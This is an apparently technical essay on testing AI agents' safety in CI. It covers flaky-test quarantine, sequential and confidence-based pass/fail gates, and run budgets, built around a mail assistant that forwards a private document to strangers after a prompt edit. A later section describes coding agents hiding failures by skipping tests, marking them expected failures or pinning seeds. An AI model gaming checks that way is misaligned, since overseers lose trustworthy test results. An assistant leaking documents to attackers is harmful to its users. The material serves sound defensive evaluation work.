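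*Athena* (Shah, 2019) describes a similar system at Dropbox, also called Athena, in more detail. If a test fails more than once within a few hours on merged code, Athena marks it as "noisy". A noisy test no longer blocks new changes, but it keeps running on merged code and can still hold up a release. Athena then reruns the test on a commit where it passed before, and quarantines it if the results flip between passing and failing on several machines. It also searches for a commit at which the test began to fail every time. If it finds one, it messages the commit's author and the team that owns the tests. Athena doubled the number of quarantines within a few months of its introduction. Shah defends this increase as an acceptable tradeoff for keeping spurious failures away from developers.

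Athena would handle the mail test badly, because it would almost never notify the author of the bad prompt edit. Ten reruns after the edit would give mixed results about 65% of the time, and Athena would treat the test as flaky. In nearly all other cases, all ten reruns would pass, and Athena would detect no problem.

### The case for quarantine

The main argument for quarantining flaky tests is that developers who see too many flaky failures learn to ignore all failures. Fowler gives the example of a suite with 100 tests, ten of them flaky. At first, developers check whether a failure came from one of the ten. Later they stop checking and miss failures in the other 90. Micco compares this to airline pilots who ignored a cockpit alarm.

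According to Mozilla's guide for Firefox developers, *Understanding Treeherder Results*, 3% to 10% of test jobs usually fail. Most of these failures are intermittent, and people sometimes mistake a regression for an intermittent failure. Habchi, Haben and colleagues (2021) interviewed 14 software practitioners about flaky tests for *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies*. Ten complained of wasted time, and three had seen developers become more willing to add flaky tests to a suite that was already unreliable.

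Quarantine therefore protects the information in the healthy tests. It is worthwhile if the flaky tests provide little information themselves, and Fowler calls them useless for detecting regressions. Parry and colleagues cite some evidence for this view from a study of 96 tests whose results depended on the order in which they ran. The study found that 94 had caused a false alarm and only two had hidden a bug, though Parry and colleagues caution that hidden bugs may go unreported because nobody notices them.

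Fowler also made an exception for tests that are supposed to vary, such as performance tests, which measure speed and give a slightly different value each time. A safety test of an agent is more like a performance test than the broken tests Fowler had in mind, because its failure rate measures the product.

### What Chromium's flaky tests caught

The best evidence on the value of flaky tests comes from Chromium, whose CI reruns a failing test up to five times and ignores the failure if any rerun passes.

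Haben and colleagues collected the results of 10,000 consecutive Chromium builds from March to December 2022, covering about 200,000 tests and 1.8 million failures. Less than 1% of the failures came from tests that failed on every rerun, which the researchers counted as real faults. They then trained a program to recognise flaky tests from the words in their source code. It learned from the first 8,000 builds, and they tried it on the failures in the last 2,000:

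| | Labelled flaky | Labelled a real fault |
|---|---|---|
| Flaky failures | 215,068 | 2,435 |
| Failures from real faults | 1,768 | 552 |

When the program labelled a failure flaky, it was right 99.2% of the time (215,068 of 216,836). Yet it also labelled 76.2% of the failures from real faults as flaky (1,768 of 2,320). Those mistakes barely lowered its accuracy because flaky failures outnumbered real ones by 94 to 1. A program that labelled every failure flaky would have missed every real fault and still been right 98.9% of the time.

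The program dismissed most of these faults by mistake, since 1,305 of the 1,768 failures came from tests with no record of flakiness in the earlier builds. The other 463 came from tests that had been flaky before, so even a perfect detector of flaky tests would have dismissed them.

Across 10,000 builds, 2,343 tests caught a fault at least once, and 897 of them (38%) were flaky in some other build. In 1,766 of the 2,415 failing builds (73%), every test that caught the fault was also flaky in another build. If Chromium had quarantined every test that was ever flaky, these builds would have passed.

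Haben and colleagues therefore recommend predicting which failures are flaky rather than which tests are. When they trained the program on individual failures, the share of faults it dismissed as flaky fell to 20.3%, but it misclassified about 19,000 flaky failures as real faults. Adding each test's running time and recent flakiness cut those false alarms to about 2,800 but raised the share of dismissed faults to 42.3%. The researchers considered neither version good enough for Chromium's CI.

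*How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) similarly treats flakiness as arising when a test runs in a particular environment, so the test's code alone can't reveal it. It also mentions a detector of this type that a company evaluated but never used, because it didn't work well on real data.

### Faults that count as flaky by definition

The Chromium results probably understate how many real faults quarantine would miss. Haben and colleagues counted a failure as a real fault only if the test also failed on every rerun, so an intermittent fault in the browser, such as the crash behind Chromium's printing test, would count as flaky. Nobody knows how many of the 1.8 million flaky failures had a cause like this. The researchers acknowledge that the opposite error is also possible, because a flaky test can happen to fail on every rerun.

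Agent safety faults are often intermittent. After the bad prompt edit, the mail test would fail six times in a row only about once in a million builds, so Chromium's rule would nearly always record its failures as flaky. Anyone who later studied those records would conclude that the mail test had never caught a fault and that quarantining it would do no harm.

One practitioner whom Habchi and colleagues interviewed had seen something similar. A memory fault in the product made tests fail intermittently, but the team recognised it only after a customer complained. Repeated runs of the relevant test then reproduced the bug. Another interviewee objected to quarantine in general because developers stop seeing the failure and the bug may reach users.

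### Evidence from Firefox and Apple

Crash reports avoid part of this problem, because an intermittent fault can crash a user's browser whatever label the CI gave it. Rahman and Rigby (2018), in *The impact of failing, flaky, and high failure tests*, compared the median number of crash reports for different builds of Firefox:

| Test results for the build | Beta builds | Production builds |
|---|---|---|
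| All tests passed | 2 | 2 |
| At least one flaky failure | 514 | 234 |
| At least one failure of any kind | 508 | 291 |
| Failures in tests that had often failed before | 585 | 780 |

According to Parry and colleagues, the study identified flaky failures by searching the test logs for the word "RANDOM", which Firefox developers commonly used. Builds with these failures had roughly as many crash reports as builds with failures in general. Production builds had the most crash reports when the tests that failed had a long record of failing, and these are probably the tests developers are most tempted to ignore.

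This association doesn't show that ignoring flaky tests caused the crashes. A build with many new changes is more likely both to fail a test and to crash. The number of crash reports also depends on how many people use a build, and a median of two is so low that the builds with no failures may have had few users. The categories also overlap, since one build can have both flaky and consistent failures. A more convincing study would compare builds with similar numbers of users and similar amounts of changed code.

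Evidence from Apple is more favourable to filtering out flakiness. *Modeling and Ranking Flaky Tests at Apple* (Kowalczyk, Nair and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that gives each test a flakiness score instead of labelling it flaky or not. On the test suites of two large services, the method reduced flakiness by 44% with less than a 1% loss in fault detection.

Apple's results are compatible with Chromium's. A ranking lets a team act on the worst tests and keep those that flake occasionally, whereas the 73% figure is for removing a test after a single flaky result. About 9.5% of Chromium's flaky tests had flaked in all of their previous 35 builds, and removing only those would probably have reduced fault detection much less. The scores also helped Apple find two causes of flakiness, which its engineers had fixed or were fixing, and such repairs lose no information. But if Apple, like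 Chromium, counted only consistent failures as faults, the 1% loss would not include intermittent faults.

### Which safety scenarios quarantine removes

Kowalczyk and colleagues based their scores on two quantities, entropy and flip rate. Entropy measures how unpredictable a result is. For a test with violation rate q, the standard formula is

H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

The flip rate is how often the result changes from one run to the next. If the runs are independent, it is

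flip rate = 2q(1 − q)

| Violation rate (q) | Entropy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.2% |
| 2% | 0.14 | 3.9% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 18% |
| 30% | 0.88 | 42% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

The bad prompt edit moves the mail test from the second row to the third, more than tripling its entropy and more than quadrupling its flip rate. A tool that quarantines tests when their scores rise could then remove the mail test because the assistant had become less safe. If the tool's limit were a 5% failure rate over the last 100 builds, then at twenty builds a day the test would probably reach it within a few days of the edit. After that, CI would show no sign that the assistant was leaking the document in one run out of ten.

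Both scores are highest at a violation rate of 50%, where the agent is as likely to fail as to pass. These borderline scenarios are often the best at showing that an agent has changed. The bad edit changes the odds of a violation from 2:98 to 10:90, which multiplies them by about 5.4. Suppose it does the same in two other scenarios, and the team runs the old and new versions 20 times each:

| Violation rate before | Violation rate after | Difference, in standard errors |
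|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.2 |
| 2% | 10% | 1.1 |
| 30% | 70% | 2.8 |

Only the scenario that started at a 30% violation rate gives strong evidence of a change, but it is also the flakiest of the three, so it would be quarantined first. For small changes in the odds, a violation rate of q moves in proportion to q(1 − q), and the flip rate is exactly 2q(1 − q). In this model, quarantining tests by flip rate therefore removes the most sensitive ones first. Real edits don't affect every scenario equally, so flip rate will track sensitivity less closely in practice.

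A commenter on the Google Testing Blog made a similar point about large tests of ordinary software. In the commenter's experience, tests that are never flaky tend never to find bugs, because the complex conditions that make a test flaky also produce the bugs.

Quarantine can still make a simple gate more useful. Suppose a suite has 40 scenarios with a violation rate of 0.1% each, six with 2% and four with 30%. If the gate blocks on any violation, about 80% of harmless builds fail. If the team quarantines the four flakiest scenarios, only 15% fail, and developers may start to take failures seriously again. But the average violation rate appears to fall from 2.7% to 0.35%, although the agent hasn't changed. The gate will also miss any edit that makes the agent worse only in those four scenarios.

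The loss could be much larger with a less consistent agent. Quarantining every scenario with mixed results would remove about 43% of the office tasks in BARC-Bench for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The removed scenarios may also share a cause. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) reports that flaky tests in ordinary software often fail in clusters, during the same runs and for the same reason, so one repair can fix many of them. In an agent, a tendency to obey instructions from strangers could make a dozen scenarios flaky. A tool that handles each test separately might quarantine all twelve without anybody noticing the pattern. The team should review its quarantined scenarios together.

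### Conditions that keep the signal

Quarantine does little harm when the fault is in the test, such as a simulated mail server that keeps stalling, though the team loses coverage until somebody repairs the test. If the assistant really is forwarding the document, quarantine hides a known weakness. Somebody should therefore read the failing transcripts to check for violations before quarantining a safety test.

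Each quarantined test needs an owner. Mozilla's *Debugging Intermittent Test Failures* describes a good way to keep owners informed. When a test begins to fail intermittently, somebody files a bug, and later failures are added to it as comments, usually once a week. One example reports five failures in 2,740 pushes (batches of submitted changes). The owner would see if that number jumped to 50 the next week.

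This works only if the test keeps running. Dropbox still runs its noisy tests on merged code, and the commenter on the Google thread described a separate suite that runs unreliable tests hundreds of times per build, if machines are free, without blocking anything. For the mail assistant, these runs would show the violation rate rising from 2% to 10%. Google also has a tool that detects changes in a test's flakiness and tries to find the commit responsible. For an agent, such an alert is more useful than automatic quarantine because a rise in flakiness may be the regression itself.

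A team should also track how many tests it isn't running. Mozilla's public dashboard, *Firefox Test Health*, shows the share of skipped tests next to the share of flaky failures. If flaky failures fall while skipped tests rise, the suite may be no more reliable than before.

An expiry date prevents a temporary quarantine from becoming permanent. Fowler's limit of one week may be too short for many repairs, given that developers took 388 days on average to fix the flaky Apache tests, but it still requires somebody to decide whether to extend the quarantine. If nobody extends it, the test should go back to blocking changes, because automatic renewal would defeat the purpose of the limit.

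Before the test returns, the team needs evidence that the repair worked. Habchi and colleagues describe an automated system for Fuchsia, Google's operating system, that reruns repaired tests before putting them back. PyTorch's *Flaky Test Resolution Guide*, written for the machine-learning library TorchRL, gives a formula for how many clean runs this takes:

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

Here p is the old failure rate and C is the desired confidence. If a test used to fail 10% of the time, 29 clean runs give 95% confidence that it no longer fails that often. At an old failure rate of 2%, the same confidence requires 149 clean runs. The guide's standard check of 20 runs would be too weak for the mail test, because an assistant that still leaked the document in 2% of runs would pass the check 67% of the time.

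An agent may never reach zero violations, so the team should decide in advance what violation rate it will accept.

While the test is quarantined, another check should cover the same risk. The mail assistant's team could rely on the rule that blocks private attachments to unknown addresses, and on that rule's replay test. If no substitute exists, the quarantined test can still block a release without blocking each merge, much as Dropbox's noisy tests do.

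Some tests may be too important to quarantine. Trunk, which sells quarantine software, recommends in *eradicating flaky tests* that teams mark tests of critical behaviour as "never quarantine" and accept the lost productivity when they flake. A test for leaked documents would be a good candidate, though with a 2% violation rate, its pass rule would need to be based on more than one run.

### Coding agents that skip tests

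A coding agent told to make the build pass may also skip a failing test, because that is often easier than repairing the product. The PyTorch guide forbids coding agents to skip a flaky test or mark it as an expected failure, and requires them to repair the underlying code and not only the test. The reason it gives is that "a flaky test indicates a flaky feature". That is too strong for ordinary software, where the test is often at fault, but it describes the mail assistant well.

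The same guide lists setting a random seed as a common fix. A coding agent could therefore follow the rules and still hide the leak by pinning the mail test's seed. The rules for a safety suite should also cover changes to seeds, thresholds, retry settings and the judge.

An agent may not always follow written instructions, but CI can enforce some of them. It can compare the list of tests that ran with the list from the previous build, and block the change if a safety test has disappeared. It can also require a person who didn't write the change to approve any changes to the quarantine list.

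## Gates that estimate how often an agent misbehaves

A single run of the mail test shows only whether the assistant forwarded the document that time. To learn how often this happens, a team can decide in advance what violation rate it will tolerate, run the test enough times to estimate the actual rate, and have the gate return pass, fail or inconclusive.

### How much a clean record proves

The formula for checking a repaired test also works in reverse. After n clean runs, it gives a 95% upper limit on the violation rate, q:

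upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent misbehaves in none of n independent test runs, the upper limit on its misbehavior rate is roughly 3/n once n reaches about 20. An agent with a rate above that limit would complete all n runs without misbehaving less than one time in 20.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on q |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

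Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to published safety benchmarks. A clean result on a benchmark of 520 prompts puts the upper limit at 0.57%. This limit is useful for common kinds of harm, but a model with a true rate of 0.1% would get the same clean result 59% of the time. Kaur therefore wants developers who report no harmful output to publish the limit as well. The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test.

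If one run has a violation, a team needs many more runs to show that the rate is below the same limit. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying trained control programs, needs 45 clean runs to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, or 77 runs if one of them fails. To show with 95% confidence that the mail assistant's violation rate is below 1%, a team needs 299 runs with no violation or 473 with one.

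### Pass, fail and inconclusive

Bhardwaj determines which of the three results to report using a confidence interval, the range of rates that fit the observed runs reasonably well. The test passes if the whole interval is on the acceptable side of the limit, fails if the whole interval is on the other side, and is inconclusive if the interval contains the limit.

Suppose the mail assistant's team tolerates a violation rate of 5% and runs the test 100 times. Using a one-sided 95% confidence limit in each direction, the test passes with at most one violation, is inconclusive with two to nine, and fails with ten or more.

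| True violation rate | Pass | Inconclusive | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (harmless edit) | 40% | 60% | under 0.01% |
| 10% (bad edit) | 0.03% | 45% | 55% |

The gate is almost never wrong when it reaches a verdict, but its results are often inconclusive. Bhardwaj's design sends inconclusive results to a person for review. That person can read the transcripts and confirm that the violations were real, but can't tell from four violations in 100 runs whether the rate is 2% or 7%. If reviewers get used to approving such results, the bad edit will go through about 45% of the time. A safety gate should hold an inconclusive change until more runs settle the question or a named person accepts the risk.

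### Testing 2% against 10% one run at a time

A fixed number of runs is wasteful when the answer is clear early. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, the sequential probability ratio test. The team chooses two violation rates to tell apart, here 2% and 10%, and the test keeps a running score. Each result changes the score by the logarithm of how much more likely that result is at 10% than at 2%:

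violation: ln(0.10 / 0.02) = +1.61

clean run: ln(0.90 / 0.98) = −0.085

If the team accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction, the limits are

±ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ±2.94

The score starts at zero. The gate blocks the change if the score reaches +2.94 and passes it at −2.94.

If the first 35 runs are clean, the score falls to −2.98 and the change passes. Two violations in the first five runs block it. Each violation cancels about 19 clean runs, so a change with one early violation needs 54 clean runs to pass. Earlier clean runs also count in a change's favour, so after 20 of them it takes three violations in a row to block it.

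For the mail assistant, this test blocks about 3% of harmless edits and misses just under 5% of edits as bad as the one in the example. It averages about 55 runs for a harmless edit and just under 40 for the bad one. A fixed plan with nearly the same error rates always takes 89 runs and blocks the change if five or more end in a violation.

A pass means only that the results fit a rate of 2% much better than a rate of 10%. After 35 clean runs, the upper limit on the violation rate is still 8.2%. An edit that raised the rate to 5% would have roughly an even chance of passing. To catch such an edit, a team has to test 2% against 5%, and passing that test takes 95 runs even with no violations.

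The number of runs is occasionally very large, so the gate needs a cap. If the gate reaches the cap without a decision, the result is inconclusive. Bhardwaj recommends a cap of 30 runs for typical pipelines, to detect drops of 15 percentage points or more. With that cap, the mail test could never produce a pass, because a pass requires at least 35 clean runs.

### What AgentAssay measured

Bhardwaj tested AgentAssay in 7,605 trials, using five models and three kinds of task: online shopping, customer support and writing code. The average trial used only 106 to 561 tokens, depending on the model, so these agents did far less than one that works through a mailbox.

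In the best-known result, sequential testing cut the number of trials by 78%, from 100 to 22. But every agent passed every trial, so the test always stopped at the same point. This is close to the best case for sequential testing. By Bhardwaj's own formula, testing a success rate of 90% against 80% would take about 54 trials on average if the agent's true rate were 90%. That saves less than half the trials, similar to the saving for the mail test.

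AgentAssay summarises each run as a behavioural fingerprint of 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its answer was and whether it ran into errors. It then checks whether two sets of runs differ, using a standard test that compares the averages of several quantities at once. Pass/fail testing detected no changes, while fingerprints detected them in 86% of cases according to the main results table, though other parts of the paper give 79% or 80%.

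The comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because the success rate was 100% throughout and pass/fail testing had no regression to find. An agent's behaviour can also change without becoming less safe. If a developer shortens the mail assistant's prompt and the summaries become briefer, the fingerprint will change even if the assistant is just as careful with private documents. The fingerprint could also miss the bad edit, which adds one forwarded message in about eight more runs out of every hundred and so hardly changes the average number of tool calls. A changed fingerprint is a good reason to run more safety tests, but it shouldn't block a change or replace those tests.

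AgentAssay reports a saving of 100% with all its techniques combined, because it reached its verdicts from stored runs. Stored runs can't reveal violations introduced after they were recorded, but they can still serve as the old version's results in a comparison, as long as the provider hasn't changed the model since.

Bhardwaj left experiments with deliberately introduced regressions for a later version of the paper. Those experiments would be the real test of a safety gate, and other work in 2026 hasn't done them either. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), for example, estimates an agent's full benchmark score from a partial run and past results, but doesn't measure whether the estimates would catch a regression or lead to the right release decision. The case for statistical gates rests mostly on well-established mathematics and much less certain assumptions about agents.

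### Comparing a new version with the old one

The sequential test above assumes that the team knows the usual rate is 2%. If it has to measure the old version as well, for instance by running both versions side by side, the uncertainty in both estimates counts. The number of runs per version is approximately

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [q_old(1 − q_old) + q_new(1 − q_new)] / (q_new − q_old)²

where z_α and z_β depend on the accepted rates of false alarms and missed regressions, and are both 1.645 for 5%. For 2% against 10%, this gives 186 runs of each version, or 372 in total, about four times as many as the fixed plan of 89. Regular nightly runs of the old version can pay for much of this in advance.

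Small differences between low rates take far more trials to detect. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts per model. Showing that one model's rate is below 1% takes only 299 prompts, if none of the responses is harmful. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), which studies how agents recover from failures, similarly finds that certifying the best recovery action would take hundreds or thousands of runs when success rates differ by 5 to 10 percentage points.

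A common mistake is to pass a change because the difference between versions was not statistically significant. With 20 runs of each version, a gate that did this using Fisher's exact test would pass the bad prompt edit about 97% of the time. Bhardwaj's rule instead allows a pass only if the test had enough runs to detect a regression of the chosen size. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

### Runs that share a scenario

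If a suite runs 30 scenarios ten times each and all 300 runs are clean, the formula gives an upper limit of 1%. But the formula assumes the runs are independent, and repeated runs of one scenario tend to have the same result. In the extreme case, where an agent always or never fails a given scenario, nine of the ten runs add no information. The team then has 30 independent results and an upper limit of 9.5%.

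Real suites fall somewhere in between. A standard correction divides the number of runs by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With ten runs each and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 runs are worth about 158, which puts the upper limit at roughly 1.9%. Kaur recommends this correction only as a first approximation, and prefers a model of the clustering itself.

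Both figures are limits on the average rate for scenarios like these. For any single scenario, ten clean runs put the upper limit on its rate at 26%.

Kaur also shows that a report can be ambiguous if it doesn't specify what was counted. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported a harmful result for four of 328 prompts, but the model had answered each prompt five times. The card doesn't include the number of harmful answers among the 1,640, so readers can't work out how often a user would have received a harmful answer.

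When comparing two versions of an agent, a team can account for clustering by resampling whole scenarios. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) does this in a study of rule checks that stop an agent from breaking an airline's policies. It ran 50 tasks five times each, with and without the checks. It then drew 50 tasks at random, allowing repeats and keeping both versions' results for each task together, and calculated the difference between the versions. It repeated this 20,000 times and took the middle 95% of the differences as the confidence interval. The method is easy to program and prevents a few unstable scenarios from making the evidence look stronger than it is.

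### Many tests at once

A 5% chance of a false alarm is tolerable for one scenario, but with 50 independent scenarios, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. Bhardwaj uses the Holm correction to keep that chance at or below 5%. The gate calculates a p-value for each scenario, which is the chance of a result at least this bad if the agent hasn't become worse. It then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest has to be below 0.05/50, or 0.1%, for its scenario to count as a regression. The next has to be below 0.05/49, and so on, until one isn't below its limit.

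This reduces sensitivity. In the fixed plan of 89 runs, the mail test would need eight violations instead of five to block a change by itself, and its chance of catching the bad edit would fall from 95% to 68%. Restoring the 95% would take nearly twice as many runs.

Inconclusive results are also a bigger problem in larger suites, because in Bhardwaj's design the suite passes only if every scenario passes. With 100 runs per scenario and a tolerated rate of 5%, a scenario in which the agent misbehaves in 2% of runs passes 40% of the time, so a suite of 50 such scenarios would almost never pass. If the rate were 0.1% in every scenario, the suite would pass about 79% of the time. A three-way gate therefore works best for agents whose usual rate is well below the tolerated rate.

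A gate can allow a few scenarios to fail by requiring a model to pass only a certain number of the tests in a suite. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) shows that the reliability of such gates depends heavily on whether the tests make the same mistakes. In one calculation, each test passes a bad model 30% of the time and fails a good one 5% of the time, and there are 100 bad candidates for every good one. If a model must pass every test, it takes eight independent tests to make 99% of the approved models good ones. With a correlation of 0.3 between the tests' underlying scores, it takes 74 tests. With a correlation of 0.5, it takes 5,182, and the gate then rejects more than nine in ten good models.

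The exact numbers don't carry over to a mail assistant, because they are calculated rather than measured on real pipelines and most edits to the assistant are presumably harmless. The effect of correlation still applies. Fifty slightly reworded versions of the mail test may all miss the same failure, so a team would learn more from a different kind of attack. Pollanen also warns against using such a gate to waive individually mandatory requirements, which belong in separate checks. For example, an assistant that leaks a document shouldn't pass because it did well on 49 other tests.

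### Looking at the results before the end

Suppose the team plans 299 runs to show that the violation rate is below 1%. One run ends in a violation, so the team extends the test to 473 runs, sees no more violations and passes the change. If the team had chosen either plan in advance, requiring no violations in 299 runs or at most one in 473, it would pass an agent with a true rate of 1% at most 5% of the time. Extending the test after a violation raises this to 7.6% because the agent gets a second chance, and more chances would raise it further.

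The sequential test avoids this problem because it accounts for checking the results after every run. Newer methods do the same for a wider range of questions. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains them as bets against the hypothesis being tested. The bets are fair if the hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against it.

For the mail test, the hypothesis is that the violation rate is at most 2%. The bettor starts with $1. Each violation multiplies the money by 5, and each clean run multiplies it by 0.918. At a rate of exactly 2% this game is fair, since 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.918 = 1. A bettor in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever turning $1 into $20, so the gate can block the change when the money reaches $20, no matter how often anyone has checked the results. The sequential test's steps are the logarithms of these multipliers.

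A similar bet can show that an agent is safe enough. The hypothesis is now that the violation rate is at least 5%, and the bettor expects 1%. Each clean run multiplies the bettor's money by 1.042 and each violation multiplies it by 0.2, so 73 clean runs are enough to reach $20. A fixed plan needs only 59 clean runs but fails at the first violation, whereas each violation in the bet adds about 39 clean runs to the number needed.

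The choice of method can matter far more than this. The method in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) also stops as soon as it has shown that a violation rate is above or below a limit, but it uses a general-purpose interval that doesn't take advantage of low rates. By its formula, showing that a rate is below 5% would take roughly 1,220 clean runs.

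These methods also suit attack tests, where a tester often picks the next attack after seeing the result of the last one. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) develops a version that controls its error rate even if the tester chooses the cases and decides when to stop during the test. *CELEUS* (2026) uses the same idea to stop an evaluation once the estimate is precise enough.

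*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that works with Inspect. It stops testing once the range of plausible scores narrows to a set width, which was 5 percentage points in the experiments. In nine trials it would have removed between 57% and 97% of about 2,000 planned runs, and the final scores changed by 0.6 percentage points on average. A safety gate, though, has to tell a harmless edit from a harmful one, and a range from 1% to 6% is narrow enough to stop testing but too wide for that. Pilditch notes that stopping early is risky when the event of interest is rare, so the tool requires a range one-fifth as wide when the rate is below 1%. None of the nine trials had a rate low enough to trigger this safeguard, which Pilditch tested separately.

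### Where the limit comes from

All these calculations need a limit, which a team can base on either how the software behaves now or how much harm the team is willing to accept.

Dutta, Shi and Misailovic (2021), in *FLEX*, take the first approach for machine-learning software. In one example, a test required a sampling program's error to stay below 0.1, and it failed in 17 of 500 runs on unchanged code. The largest error in those samples was about 0.15, but more runs could produce a larger one. FLEX therefore fits a curve to the highest values, a method hydrologists use to estimate the height of rare floods. From 100 samples, it estimated that 99.9% of runs would stay below 0.2. A million further runs were consistent with this estimate, and the developers adopted 0.2 as the new limit.

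FLEX proposed a fix for 28 of 35 flaky tests, though nine of the fixes only told the test framework to rerun a failing test. Developers had accepted nine and rejected six of the 19 fixes that the researchers submitted.

This is better than guessing, but it assumes, as Dutta and colleagues state, that the code under test is correct. Suppose the gate for the mail assistant runs the test 89 times and the team wants a false alarm in no more than one build in a thousand. If the team samples the assistant before the bad edit, the gate should block at eight violations. If the team samples it after the edit, because the test has started to fail and somebody wants the test fixed, the same calculation sets the limit at 20, and the gate approves the regression.

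A limit for detecting regressions should therefore come only from runs made before the change under test. Even then, the limit can drift upward if each new version becomes the baseline for the next. If five edits each raise the violation rate by one percentage point, the rate could go from 2% to 7% without any comparison failing. With 186 runs of each version, the gate would catch the first edit, from 2% to 3%, only about 15% of the time. The team also needs a fixed limit that applies to every version.

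Kaur derives such a limit from the costs of the two errors. If shipping an unsafe model is L times as costly as a needless delay, and the odds that the model is unsafe were O before the test, a clean record has to multiply those odds by no more than

1 / (L × O)

For the mail assistant, suppose one edit in ten is as bad as the example, so the odds are 1 to 9, and a missed regression does 100 times as much harm as a needless delay. Each clean run multiplies the odds by 0.918, so 29 clean runs are enough. If the missed regression does 1,000 times as much harm, it takes 56. Teams will rarely know this ratio precisely, but the result isn't very sensitive to it, and writing it down makes it harder to loosen the limit after an inconvenient failure. Any later change to the limit should be made separately from the edit that failed and have its own reviewer.

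### When one violation should be enough

Some people won't tolerate any rate of misbehavior for the most harmful acts, because nobody wants to sign a document that allows an agent to delete a customer's files in 1% of runs. Song requires every trial to succeed for rules about safety, the agent's authority and when it must decline to act, but allows a lower threshold, such as 95%, for other rules.

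However, Song's release criteria use only three to five trials per case. Five clean trials leave an upper limit of 45% on the violation rate, so "zero tolerance" describes how the team responds when it sees a violation, but gives very little information about how often violations happen. The rule also discourages testing, because a team under pressure to ship can satisfy it by running fewer trials. An agent with a violation rate of 0.1% would pass five trials 99.5% of the time, but fail a test of 2,995 runs 95% of the time.

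The tolerated rate for very harmful acts may be too low to test. Suppose an assistant handles 100,000 messages a day and the team would accept one catastrophic act a year. That rate is one in 36.5 million runs, and showing that the agent meets it would take about 109 million runs without a catastrophic act. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

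Kaur's analysis also supports taking a single violation seriously when harm is very rare. A clean record is then expected whether or not the model is acceptable, so it is weak evidence. A confirmed violation is more informative. Clean runs can't rule out that the agent is capable of the act, but a violation that testers can reproduce shows that it is.

Testing each stage of a harmful act separately can sometimes help testers estimate how often an agent would complete it. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task with four stages that an agent has to complete in order. Testers start the agent at the beginning of each stage ten times, and it fails every time. If a failure always sends the agent back to the first stage, testers can claim from these 40 results, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing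 the whole task within 169 attempts at individual stages. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that claim for only ten attempts. The calculation also assumes that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than from the testers' prepared starting points, and the tests can't check this assumption.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if the team separates merging from releasing. As with fresh attacks, the team can still merge an edit that hasn't changed the rate of a harmful act. But one confirmed violation of the worst kind is a good reason to stop a release, whatever the estimated rate, until the team has removed the agent's ability to repeat it. Code that requires the user's approval before the agent deletes files or sends them to a stranger can do this far more reliably than another prompt edit.

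### Dividing runs between commits, nights and releases

It is impractical to run every scenario several hundred times for every commit. In ordinary software, a team can save time by running only the tests that cover the changed code. But *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* points out that a change to an agent doesn't directly show which test questions it affects. For example, changing an instruction about formatting could in principle change how the mail assistant treats strangers.

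To check each commit for broad damage, the team can run every scenario a few times and add up the violations. Suppose there are 50 scenarios, the agent commits a violation in about 2% of runs of each, and the team runs each one twice. If six or more violations in the 100 runs block the change, the check will stop an edit that raises every scenario's rate to 10% about 94% of the time, and a harmless edit only 1.5% of the time. The check is almost useless against an edit that raises only the mail test's rate to 10%, because that adds just 0.16 violations to the total on average.

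The nightly run can check for that kind of damage, since it covers a whole day's commits. The team runs the sequential test on each scenario but raises the blocking limit from 2.94 to 6.86. This lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 0.1% per scenario, or at most about 5% per night for all 50. Catching the bad edit now takes about 85 runs on average instead of just under 40. A night with nothing wrong takes about 2,900 runs in total. The release gate in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) took about six seconds per additional test, and at that speed the runs would take a little under five hours one after another. Long agent runs are much slower, but a team can run many at once. If a scenario fails, the team keeps the day's changes out of any release while it searches for the commit responsible.

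Before a release, the fixed limits matter more than the comparison with the previous day's results. The team can run each of its most serious scenarios 299 times and require no violations, or plan 473 runs of each and allow one. New attacks also belong in these pre-release tests.

| When | Runs | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Each commit | 100 in total | Catch edits that make the agent worse across many scenarios |
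| Each night | About 2,900 in total | Catch a rise from 2% to 10% in a single scenario |
| Each release | 299 or 473 per serious scenario | Show that the rate is below 1% |

The right numbers depend mainly on what a run costs. At 10 cents a run, the nightly tests would cost about $290. At $5 a run, Bhardwaj's low-end figure for a complex run of a frontier agent, they would cost $14,500. Most teams would then have to test fewer scenarios each night or catch only larger regressions.

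The mail assistant would almost certainly fail this release test even without the bad edit, because an agent with a 2% violation rate has a 0.2% chance of completing 299 clean runs. To pass, the team would have to make the assistant more resistant to the attack or add the rule that blocks private attachments to unknown addresses. If they add the rule, the release test should count documents that get past it, and the nightly runs should still count every attempt to send one.
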